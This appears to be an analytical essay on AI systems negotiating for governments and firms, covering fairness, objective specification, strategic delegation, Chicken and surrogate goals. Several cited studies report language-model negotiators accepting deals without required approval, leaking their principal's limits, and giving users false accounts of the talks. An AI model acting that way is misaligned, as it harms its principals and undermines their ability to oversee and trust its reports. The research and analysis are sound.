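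Negotiators who don't trust each other can still look for joint gains by making offers that cover several issues at once. Bill doesn't have to reveal how much he likes the pen if he can propose two packages and see which one Jack prefers. In a meta-analysis, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) found that frequent use of such offers predicted higher joint gains, even after controlling for how much information the parties shared. In a separate sample of senior managers, those with low trust used these offers more often than those with high trust. Software can generate packages with little computation, so this may be the easiest part of pursuing joint benefit to automate.

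### Giving away the principal's share

The main objection to a fair negotiator is that it has no right to concede land on its government's behalf for the sake of fairness. If A knows that B's cost of fighting is 0.2 and can make one final demand, A can get 0.7, because B would rather accept 0.3 than fight. A negotiator that asks for only 0.55 on A's behalf gives up 0.15, which is more than A would lose from war damage. A government that found out might reasonably see this as a breach of the loyalty an agent owes its principal.

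The objection applies only to the choice between deals that are better for one side and worse for the other. Finding better trades can help both sides. When Bill's negotiator discovers that Jack hardly values his own pen, Bill gains too, so a loyal negotiator should look for such trades.

For those deals, a defender of fairness can argue that harsh terms may not last. Suppose B accepts 0.3 but later breaks the agreement with probability r, and war follows. A then expects 0.7 − 0.3r from the harsh settlement. The equal split of the gain gives A 0.55, so even if it is certain to hold, durability alone justifies it only when r is above one half. A small risk that B breaks the agreement would justify only a small concession.

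A also can rarely be sure that its demand is final. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, analyses two self-interested players who each choose how tough to be. Being tougher wins a larger share but makes breakdown more likely. In the only equilibrium, they split the gain equally, so a loyal negotiator would reach the fair division without caring about fairness. But this holds only when the players are evenly matched. In the same model, a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share, so a loyal negotiator facing one would take the larger share.

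The better defence of a negotiator that pursues fairness is that its principal can authorise it to do so. A government may want a settlement that its citizens regard as just, or a retailer may want a reputation for treating suppliers well. A negotiator that carries out such a wish is not disloyal. A developer who builds a preference for fairness into the software without telling the buyer cannot use this defence.

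A's government could also limit the licence by telling its negotiator to choose the demand that is best for B among those that lower A's payoff by no more than 0.03 on average. With B's cost hidden, the negotiator would demand about 0.54 instead of 0.65, and the risk of war would fall from 37.5% to about 10%.

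## Can the objective be stated when interests and beliefs are uncertain?

A negotiator can keep the loss from fairness below 0.03 only if it has numbers for how each demand affects A's payoff. The territory example provides those numbers, but a real government would have to supply them itself while unsure what it wants, what it would get if the talks failed, and what the other side would accept.

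Strictly speaking, only what the principal wants is part of the objective. The other two are facts about the world, which a negotiator with the right objective can still get wrong. But to an observer, a mistake about any of the three can look like an aggressive objective.

Suppose A's negotiator demands 0.70 instead of the payoff-maximising 0.65. A's government may really not mind the damage from a war, the developer may have left that damage out when estimating A's payoff from war, or the negotiator may assume that B's cost of fighting could be as high as 0.5 when it is never above 0.4. Each of these leads to a demand of exactly 0.70 and a 50% chance of war, so B can't tell them apart. A needs to know which one is responsible, because better intelligence about B will not correct a negotiator that leaves out A's own losses.

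### Listing the issues and trade-offs

The first step is to list what the parties are bargaining over and how much each issue matters to the principal. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, do this for software that British Telecom could use when quoting for a customer's network. Before quoting, the company has to buy a credit check on the customer, and its software bargains over the price, the quality, the completion time and the penalty for breach of contract. Each issue gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each possible result on an issue gets a score from 0 to 1. A contract's score is the weighted sum:

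Contract score = (weight of issue 1 × score on issue 1) + (weight of issue 2 × score on issue 2) + …

Suppose that only price and time matter, the price can be anything from £10 to £30, and a check takes one to five days. The best result on each issue scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the scores in between follow a straight line.

| Offer | Score if price has a weight of 0.6 | Score if price has a weight of 0.7 |
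|---|---|---|
| £20, one day | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| £12, four days | 0.640 | 0.705 |

Few managers could say whether their weight on price is 0.6 or 0.7, yet which offer is better depends on it. An easier question is whether they would pay £8 more to have the result three days sooner. They would if their weight is 0.6, which makes each day saved worth £3.33, but not if it is 0.7, which makes each day worth only £2.14.

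Software can choose such questions systematically. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024), in *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*, start with a probability for each possible set of user weights and look for the questions that would reduce the uncertainty most. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, consider whether a question is worth asking, given how much the negotiator expects to gain from more accurate beliefs. If the two weights in the table are equally likely, asking raises the expected score from 0.675 to about 0.703, a gain worth less than £1. That does not justify interrupting a manager over one credit check, but it might if the answer applied to thousands.

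Leaving out an issue can do more harm than getting its weight slightly wrong, because the negotiator will give away an omitted issue for nothing. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well software works with its users, includes preferences the user has not stated, flexible preferences, and preferences that nobody can satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock. Flexible preferences are especially important in a negotiation, because software that treats them as fixed may conclude that there is no bargaining range when there is one.

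### Setting the no-deal value

The next step is to work out what the principal gets if the talks fail. For the credit check, that is the score of the next-best provider, allowing for the delay. State A expects 0.5 from fighting over the territory, less 0.1 for the damage.

Suppose the developer forgets the damage and sets A's no-deal value at 0.5. The negotiator then bargains as it would for a leader who bears none of the damage from a war. It demands 0.70, and the chance of war rises from 37.5% to 50%. The negotiator calculates that A will get 0.60 on average, but A actually gets 0.55. That is only 0.006 less than A could have had, so anyone who checked only A's average payoff would hardly notice the error, even though it makes war a third more likely.

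A no-deal value can also go out of date during the talks. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested language models that bargained for a simulated person over things such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. In 30% of the situations, the person raised the minimum they would accept on the third turn. Of the agreements the models reached after that, 13% met the old minimum but not the new one.

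### Estimating what the other side will accept

Faratin and colleagues point out that a negotiator usually doesn't know how the other side values different outcomes, how it reasons, what limits it has, or even whether a deal is possible. A negotiator that starts with a probability for each type of opponent can revise those probabilities after every offer.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, revise estimates of an opponent's preferences using both its offers and its messages. Suppose a buyer thinks a credit agency is equally likely to give price a weight of 0.8 or 0.3, and the agency then writes that price is important to it. The method assumes that the probability of such a message equals the weight, so the probability that the weight is 0.8 rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. Offers change the estimates in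 a similar way. The method assumes that the opponent concedes gradually, so an offer is good evidence for a set of preferences if, under those preferences, it is worth about as much to the opponent as the opponent would demand at that stage.

Konishi and colleagues tested this on a dispute between six parties over a sports facility, with GPT-4.1 playing all of them. Of 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone. For each method, the table shows how often the final proposal was one of these three in 500 negotiations where all six parties used that method.

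| How the parties estimated each other's preferences | Full agreement |
|---|---|
| No separate estimate | 37% |
| The language model guessed the values directly | 32% |
| Calculation from offers only | 56% |
| Calculation from offers and words | 62% |

Most of the improvement came from keeping track of the offers. Asking the model to guess the numbers gave slightly worse results than not asking. Konishi and colleagues used only one scenario and one model, and they assumed the parties' messages were broadly truthful. The method also estimates only what the other parties care about, not the least they would accept, which is the only thing A needs to know in the territory example.

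Some programs estimate preferences more simply. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating program that updates its estimate with every offer, based on how often different terms appear. It separately estimates the opponent's strategy, since a party that keeps asking for early delivery may want it or may be planning to trade it away. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a program that asks the other side about its preferences and checks the answers against the other side's behaviour. If the answer is unclear, the program assumes that the other side's preferences are the opposite of its own. It could therefore miss easy agreements on terms that both sides want. Faratin and colleagues recall a case in which a police union and a city government discovered during their talks that both wanted the police commissioner fired.

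The second error in the territory example concerns B. Suppose A's negotiator has the right no-deal value but believes that B's cost of fighting could be anything up to 0.8, when the true limit is 0.4. If d is again the amount by which its demand exceeds half, it thinks the chance of war is d / 0.8, so it calculates

A's supposed payoff = 0.5 + 0.875d − 1.25d²

and chooses d = 0.35. It demands 0.85, expecting a 44% chance of war and a payoff of 0.653. War in fact follows 87.5% of the time, and A gets 0.125 × 0.85 + 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.456. A would have done better to demand half, which was certain to bring it 0.5.

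Overestimating B's cost makes war more likely than underestimating it does. If A puts the limit at 0.6, it demands 0.75 and war follows 62.5% of the time. If it puts the limit at 0.2, it demands 0.55 and war follows 12.5% of the time. A's expected payoff is 0.531 in both cases, so its own payoff gives it no reason to avoid the first mistake more than the second.

Good information about B is therefore valuable. Dor-Shifer, Azoulay-Schwartz and Kraus (2006), in *The value of information in negotiations with incomplete information*, calculate what a buyer or seller should pay to learn the other's no-deal value. In the territory example, A would get 0.7 on average if it could observe B's cost and 0.556 if it couldn't, so knowing it is worth up to 0.144 to A.

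### When knowing the other side's preferences does not help

Those figures assume that the negotiator makes the best use of whatever it learns, which language models may not do. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, car model, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other side cared about, with advice on using it to get better terms. Each condition had 100 negotiations, with new preferences each time. On the scale below, 0 is the value of no deal to a side and 1 is the value of its ideal contract.

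| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be partly chance, since each average has a standard error of almost 0.02, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller. When only the buyer had it, the buyer's score barely changed.

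The models' reasoning did reflect the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to compare the negotiators' reasoning with the other side's true priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, buyers with the list had identified more than 70% of these priorities correctly. This is less impressive given that the answers were in their instructions, but even negotiators without a list did better than chance.

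Negotiators that moved towards what they thought the other side wanted failed to ask for anything in return, and they usually gained nothing on their own priorities. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the car model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

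Cosentino and colleagues then made the negotiators write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. Among negotiators who knew each other's preferences, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In a repeat of the main experiment with DeepSeek-R1, giving the seller the list again helped the buyer, by 0.070, but not the seller.

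The instructions may explain part of this result. They sorted each side's preferences into "critical", "important" and "flexible" without giving weights, so a seller could not work out how many dollars a longer delivery time was worth. Each side was also told to maximise its own outcome and then, a few lines later, read that "Making a deal is important!" A seller that conceded too easily may have been following the second instruction. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

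A developer could respond by having the language model only read the messages and suggest probabilities, while ordinary code calculates the offer, as it does in the territory example. The inputs would still contain errors, but a person could at least find them.

### Formulas, rewards and written instructions

A numerical payoff makes the trade-offs explicit. An inspector can read the formula for A's payoff and see whether it includes the 0.1 lost in a war. But anything the developer did not think of is missing from the formula, so the negotiator gives it a value of zero. A precise number can also hide a poor guess, such as the belief that B's cost could be as high as 0.8.

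A developer who uses a training reward can state exactly what earned a high score, but not what the software learned from it. A negotiator trained on disputes where B's cost could reach 0.8 may go on demanding 0.85 where the limit is 0.4, and the reward would not reveal this. A developer who combines several aims in one reward must still decide how much each should count. This applies to the score described in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which adds a second measure to profit to match human preferences better. The paper reports that training on this score raised the agreement rate of several models.

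A language model also has objectives from its earlier training. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), developers mostly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which leaves out loyalty to a principal. In a test negotiation over a rental, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, trace this kind of problem to the usual assumption that an assistant has only one person to help. A negotiator talks to two parties, and helping one may harm the other.

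Written instructions are the easiest to produce but usually leave the most unstated. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that older software agents worked from goals a programmer had written out explicitly, while a language model's behaviour depends on knowledge that is hard to inspect. It also notes that natural language is ambiguous.

Suppose A's government tells its negotiator to "win". If winning means getting more than half the territory, a demand of 0.51, with a 2.5% risk of war, fits the instruction, and so does a demand of 0.85, with an 87.5% risk. An instruction to settle the dispute "on our terms", like the one given to one side in a crisis game, has the same defect. Neither instruction specifies how bad war would be compared with losing territory, so the negotiator can't tell how much risk to accept for more territory. It has to infer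 this from its training, where "winning" may be associated with wars and board games.

The government could instead write, "Treat the damage from a war as equal to losing a tenth of the territory." This is still plain English, but it quantifies the damage from conflict. It leaves out harm to other countries and A's attitude to risk, which would each need their own sentence.

### Ranges, caution and referral

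If A isn't sure whether B's cost has a limit of 0.4 or 0.8, it can give each limit a probability and choose the demand with the highest expected payoff. A more cautious negotiator would choose the demand whose worst result is best, which here means planning for a limit of 0.4. The table compares these methods when the two limits are equally likely.

| Method | Demand | War, and A's payoff, if the limit is 0.4 | War, and A's payoff, if the limit is 0.8 |
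|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 0.8 | 0.85 | 87.5%, 0.456 | 43.8%, 0.653 |
| Assume the midpoint, 0.6 | 0.75 | 62.5%, 0.531 | 31.3%, 0.641 |
| Weigh both limits equally | 0.72 | 54.2%, 0.545 | 27.1%, 0.631 |
| Plan for the worst case | 0.65 | 37.5%, 0.556 | 18.8%, 0.603 |

If A weighs both limits, it demands less than if it assumes their midpoint, because assuming the midpoint understates the damage a high demand does when the limit is low. Planning for the worst case leaves A up to 0.05 worse off than making the best demand for each limit, while wrongly assuming 0.8 leaves it 0.1 worse off. But planning for the worst case requires somebody to decide which bad cases are plausible. If A includes the case where B loses almost nothing by fighting, the cautious demand falls to half.

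Another remedy is to let the negotiator consult a person. If A could find out which limit was correct before making its demand, its expected payoff would rise from 0.588 to 0.605, so consulting the intelligence service is worthwhile if the delay reduces that payoff by less than about 0.017.

Liu's experiment includes a workable rule for referral. The negotiator may accept offers above one threshold on its own, must refuse offers below a lower one, and must ask about those in between. State A could set the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.4. But A's risk of war comes from what it demands, not what it accepts, so it would also need to require approval for any demand above half.

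Language models do not follow such rules reliably. Liu tested 17 models with openly available weights on 1,435 scenarios each. The best model reached the right outcome without breaching its duties in 75% of scenarios, and the four worst did so in 6% to 8%. A simple program with fixed rules did so in 92%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved a breach, such as accepting an offer without the required approval or telling the other side the principal's limit. When Liu added code to check one model's binding decisions, it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements but could not stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages. He did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

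Consulting the user can also change how the negotiator behaves. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the model had a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a user played by another language model, who had to approve the final deal. Consultation raised the user's payoff by 13.7% on average. A single conversation at the start produced about half of that gain, and a user who answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

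However, the share of negotiations in which a model presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the model told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". If A's government said it would like 0.65 but would accept half, and its negotiator called 0.65 non-negotiable, B would fight whenever its cost of fighting was below 0.15.

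The models also misinformed their own users, giving a false account of the talks or leaving out an important alternative in about 13% of negotiations. Rates of misconduct towards the user ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. A's government should therefore see B's actual messages, because its approval is a weak safeguard if it has to rely on the negotiator's account of what B offered.

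### Testing a specification

A high average score in a competition is weak evidence that a specification is right. In *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) analysed the 2022 negotiation competition and found that the programs' ranking depended on whether he scored them by their own payoff, by everyone's combined payoff or by a game-theoretic standard. Average payoff also depended on which other programs took part. He concluded that no single measure is reliable in all cases.

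Testing the parts separately is more informative. To check the objective, the principal can choose the better outcome in each of several pairs, including some outcomes without a deal, and see whether the negotiator ranks them the same way. The pairs should be new, since a formula will usually fit the answers used to build it. To check the no-deal value, a company can look at what happened after earlier talks failed. To check beliefs about the other side, it can record the predicted chance that each offer will succeed and compare the predictions with the results. If suppliers accept only half of the offers that the negotiator gave an 80% chance, its beliefs are wrong, whatever its objective is.

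States cannot check their beliefs about war this way. To tell a 37.5% risk from a 50% risk with reasonable confidence, A would need results from more than 60 similar disputes. It can still ask how wrong its beliefs would have to be before its demand became a mistake. Let L be the highest cost that war could have for B. Compared with demanding half, A gains d if B accepts, which has probability 1 − d/L, and loses 0.1 if B fights, which has probability d/L. The demand is worth making only if

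d × (1 − d/L) > 0.1 × d/L, which simplifies to L > d + 0.1.

Suppose B's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and L, and war would cost A 0.1. A demand of 0.65 then beats an even split as long as L is above 0.25, so A could misjudge B's cost by a fairly large amount and still do better by demanding 0.65. A demand of 0.85 beats an even split only if L is above 0.45. If war would actually cost A 0.3, even a demand of 0.65 would need L to be above 0.45, and A would do better to ask for half if L were lower.

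## Does a known objective invite exploitation or mutual toughness?

Even a government that could state exactly what it wants might do better to give its negotiator a different objective. The other side reacts to what it thinks the negotiator will accept, so a negotiator known for refusing compromises may win better terms than one that shares its government's preferences. Economists call this tactic strategic delegation, and the danger is that the other side can use it too.

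### The value of binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asks how a buyer could convince a seller that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller may not believe a bluff, so Schelling suggests making the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he does. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

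A representative can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims. A principal can also send an agent with instructions that are hard to change. But Schelling warns that the talks will fail if a party binds itself to terms the other side cannot accept, as may happen.

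In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) studied a milder kind of manipulation. Two parties divide a single good by the Nash solution, and each can misstate its attitude to risk. The risk-averse country in the tariff example, which got 0.33 instead of 0.5, would have done better to claim that it didn't mind gambles. Each party gains by making this claim whatever the other does, and they end up dividing the good equally. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considered several goods at once. He found that when both parties misstate their preferences, one possible result is roughly the division that two people with equal incomes would reach by buying the goods at market prices.

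Both parties in these models distort their preferences and still reach a deal because they can misstate only how much they value the goods, not how good their alternative to agreement is. A state misstates its alternative when it exaggerates what it expects from war.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that delegation can even produce cooperation. Each principal signs a contract with an agent, and everyone knows both contracts before the agents act. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Fershtman and colleagues proved that the right contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium. For example, A could pay its agent only for a share of at least 0.55, and B could pay its agent only for at least 0.45. Both agents then get paid only if they agree on exactly that division. But contracts with targets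 of 0.65 and 0.35 would work equally well, so the two governments still have to agree on which pair to sign.

Strategic delegation works only if the other side can see the negotiator's objective and the principal cannot secretly change it. If Schelling's buyer could secretly cancel his bet, the seller would have no reason to give in.

### A game of Chicken over the territory

Suppose again that both states know B's cost of fighting is 0.2, so war is worth 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B. Each government gives its negotiator a no-deal value, which may be false. The negotiators see both values and split the apparent gain from peace equally. If there is no apparent gain, the states fight.

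With honest values, the gain is 0.3 and, as before, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. If only A's government raises its negotiator's no-deal value by 0.2, to 0.6, the apparent gain falls to 0.1 and A gets 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. If B's government also adds 0.2, the values sum to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. No division of the territory can then satisfy both negotiators, so the states go to war and get their true war values, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B.

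| | B's negotiator is honest | B's negotiator adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's negotiator is honest** | A 0.55, B 0.45 | A 0.45, B 0.55 |
| **A's negotiator adds 0.2** | A 0.65, B 0.35 | A 0.40, B 0.30 |

This is a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each government wants to be tough if the other is honest, and honest if the other is tough. The game has two stable results, one in which only A is tough and one in which only B is, and each government prefers the one in which it is tough.

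If neither government knows what the other will do, both may choose at random. In that equilibrium, each is tough two-thirds of the time, and war follows in 4/9 of disputes, or about 44%. A then expects 0.483 and B expects 0.383, so both do worse than if they had both been honest. Neither state has private information about the cost of war in this example. They fight because each government chose its instructions without knowing the other's.

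Exaggeration does not always lead to war. If A adds an amount a to its no-deal value and B adds b, then

A's share = 0.55 + (a − b) / 2, provided that a + b is no more than 0.3.

If both add 0.15, they get the same shares as two honest negotiators, but any further exaggeration means war. This sudden jump from peace to certain war makes the game Chicken. In Rasmusen's model, the risk of breakdown rises gradually with toughness. Real crises may be more like Rasmusen's model when talks can fail gradually, and more like Chicken when each government has publicly ruled out backing down.

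### What happens when B knows about a conflict penalty

A conflict penalty has the opposite effect of an exaggerated no-deal value. If B knows that A's negotiator subtracts an extra 0.1 for war, it is as if A's no-deal value were 0.3. The apparent gain from peace becomes 0.4, and an equal split gives A 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A gives up 0.05 of the territory and gets nothing in return, because two honest negotiators would have kept the peace anyway.

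Against an opponent that did not adapt, A lost only about 0.006 from the same penalty, which also reduced the risk of war. The two cases are not quite comparable, since B's cost was hidden when B did not adapt, but the eightfold difference in A's loss suggests that B's reaction can matter much more than the caution itself.

B's government can exploit the penalty further by giving its own negotiator a no-deal value of 0.65. The apparent gain from a deal is then 0.05, and A gets 0.325, which is less than it expects from war. A can prevent this by forbidding its negotiator to accept less than 0.4. Any negotiator with a conflict penalty should have such a limit. In Payne's simulated crises, opponents did exploit one model's restraint.

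The penalty looks better if both sides adopt it. When both negotiators have a penalty of 0.1, A still gets 0.55 and B 0.45, but their apparent gain from peace grows from 0.3 to 0.5, which leaves more room for mistakes and exaggeration. If both governments then add 0.2 to their no-deal values, the values come to 0.5 and 0.4 after the penalty, and the negotiators can still agree. A government that wants its negotiator to be cautious therefore has good reason to ask its rival to do the same.

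### Hidden, faked and verified objectives

If B can't see the instructions A gives its negotiator, A does best to give the true value of no deal. Overstating that value brings A no better terms and can cause a war that harms both states. Suppose B's negotiator expects A's to be honest and makes a final offer of 0.55. A's negotiator has secret instructions to treat war as worth 0.6, so it refuses, and A gets only 0.4 from the war.

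Keeping its objective secret also protects a negotiator with a conflict penalty, but perhaps not for long. In the 2011 negotiation competition, the best programs exploited opponents that conceded steadily, without seeing those opponents' scoring functions. If A's negotiator runs on a commercial language model, B may be able to buy access to the same model and practise against it.

A would do even better by faking an objective, if B believed it. A's government could publish a no-deal value of 0.6 while secretly letting its negotiator accept anything above 0.4. A might then get 0.65 without risking war. But B can also see that A has this incentive, so it has as much reason to ignore the published value as Germany had to ignore Russian warnings in 1914.

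If B can verify the objective, promises become more credible, but so do threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either learns of the other's commitment. Together they have then demanded 120% of the resource, and even perfect verification only confirms that neither can back down.

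### Agreements about instructions

Governments that can inspect each other's instructions can also make their own instructions conditional on what they find. A's government could tell its negotiator to use its honest value of 0.4 if B's negotiator uses its honest value of 0.3, and to use 0.6 otherwise. If B's government adopts the matching rule, both negotiators are honest. If B then switched to 0.5, A's negotiator would switch to 0.6, and B would get 0.3 from war instead of 0.45 from a settlement. Software could apply the rule automatically, but A would have to be willing to let a war happen if B broke the agreement.

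It also helps if governments can revise their instructions before the negotiators start. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. If the owners can observe and renegotiate these contracts before they become common knowledge, they can coordinate on any market equilibrium that earns them at least as much as they would have made without renegotiation. This includes the equilibrium with the highest joint profit, presumably at their customers' expense. For A and B, a period for revision would remove the delay that trapped the two AIs, unless either government had already made its demand irrevocable.

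Agreeing on the terms is harder. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that two players in Chicken may each expect the other to swerve. If they are contesting a territory worth 1, A might expect to get 0.65 without an agreement, and B 0.55. These expectations add up to 1.2, so no division of the territory looks like an improvement to both players. Each also has a motive to claim this confidence without having it.

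*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose violation other players can detect from what happens in the game. One kind is "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. If A promises not to mobilise its army, for example, B can see whether A has kept the promise. In a real dispute, B could not check A's no-deal value in the same way. B could read the value in A's instructions but could not tell whether it was what A really expected from war.

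### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Two states may be able to avoid war without agreeing on who would have won the game of Chicken. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the negotiators' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the negotiators would have behaved.

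In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country arms, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The parliaments instead tell their commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war, and not to raise armies. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

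| Choices | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Payoffs the commissions must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as they did with armies, so they should make the same demands. If both would have demanded the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −5, and in every other case nothing changes. The parliaments don't need to know how likely a clash is, or which country would have yielded.

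The false payoff of −5 is essential because, if the commissions used the real payoffs without armies, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Each country would then always get 1, even if it would otherwise have got 2. Keeping the old incentives means that the country that would have won loses nothing.

This reasoning assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament must also make its instructions binding and conditional on the other's. Otherwise, Bobbesia could wait for Aliceland to disarm and then invade.

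The governments can apply the same idea to the territory by agreeing that if the negotiators fail to settle, each state will take half of the land instead of fighting. The negotiators must still bargain as if failure meant war. If both are tough, A gets 0.5 instead of 0.4 and B gets 0.5 instead of 0.3. If they settle, the terms stay the same.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the parties honour the result of a simulated war. In the territory example, a simulated war would leave the loser with nothing, so whichever state lost would rather start a real war than accept the result. An even split is easier to enforce because it gives both states more than they expect from fighting.

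### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals apply this approach to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named and published it in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls the new goal a "honeypot" because it draws threats away from what the agent's principal really cares about.

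*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice could threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Before she makes any threat, Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about her burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success.

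Suppose the advertising would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales, and his agent refuses 40% of such demands. If Alice always carries out her threats when refused, Bob loses $400 on average from the advertising. If she threatens to burn money instead, he avoids this loss, even though he is no better at resisting threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt this surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios and older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each scenario included an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the first two equally often and ignore the third.

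Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better, in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers that version in a separate conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Training GPT-3.5 on suitable answers worked about as well but had more side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, training changed the model's choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with at most 1 to 5 for the three-step method.

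The experiment shows that a model can treat the two threats alike when its only choice is whether to give in. GPT-4 generated the threats beforehand, and the researchers filtered and corrected them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real Alice would choose to burn money.

### Objections to safer failure

The most serious objection is that making failure safer encourages tougher demands. In the territory example, suppose the governments first agree on the even split as the fallback, then choose their negotiators' no-deal values. Being tough rather than honest now gets A 0.5 instead of 0.45 if B is tough, and 0.65 instead of 0.55 if B is honest. A should therefore always be tough, and so should B. The negotiators would never settle, and the states would always fall back on the even split.

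That is harmless while both governments keep the agreement, but if one leaves it after both have committed to being tough, they go to war. The even split also gives A less than the 0.55 it would have got from two honest negotiators, so the change is no longer safe for A.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this problem. One requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if its opponent had not joined the arrangement. The other requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its opponent would not join. A government could meet the second condition by fixing its negotiator's no-deal value before agreeing on the fallback, while war is still a real possibility. But its rival would have to verify what the government would have demanded in circumstances that never arose.

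*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that replace a wasteful result with a better one when their demands clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part, and its method leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded. In the territory example, A must therefore get at least 0.45 and B at least 0.35 when both are tough, and an even split meets both minimums. The conditions include assumptions about how opponents will behave if they refuse to take part, and the Center considers those assumptions open to question.

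The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the journal version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an option that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both countries demand it. Aliceland would prefer this to the original proposal, but Bobbesia would not. They suggest that a country could accept whichever improvement its rival proposes, since either one prevents the war. This makes sense for a country that fears war more than losing the desert, but if both countries hold out for the improvement they prefer, they are again playing Chicken.

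Private information is a particular problem for surrogate goals. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener, Alice, who knows better than her target, Bob, how much she would lose by carrying out each threat, including damage to her reputation. If burning money would embarrass her more than running advertisements, she will keep threatening to advertise. If Bob compensates by making his agent more responsive to threats to burn money, he may overdo it and attract threats that Alice would not otherwise have made.

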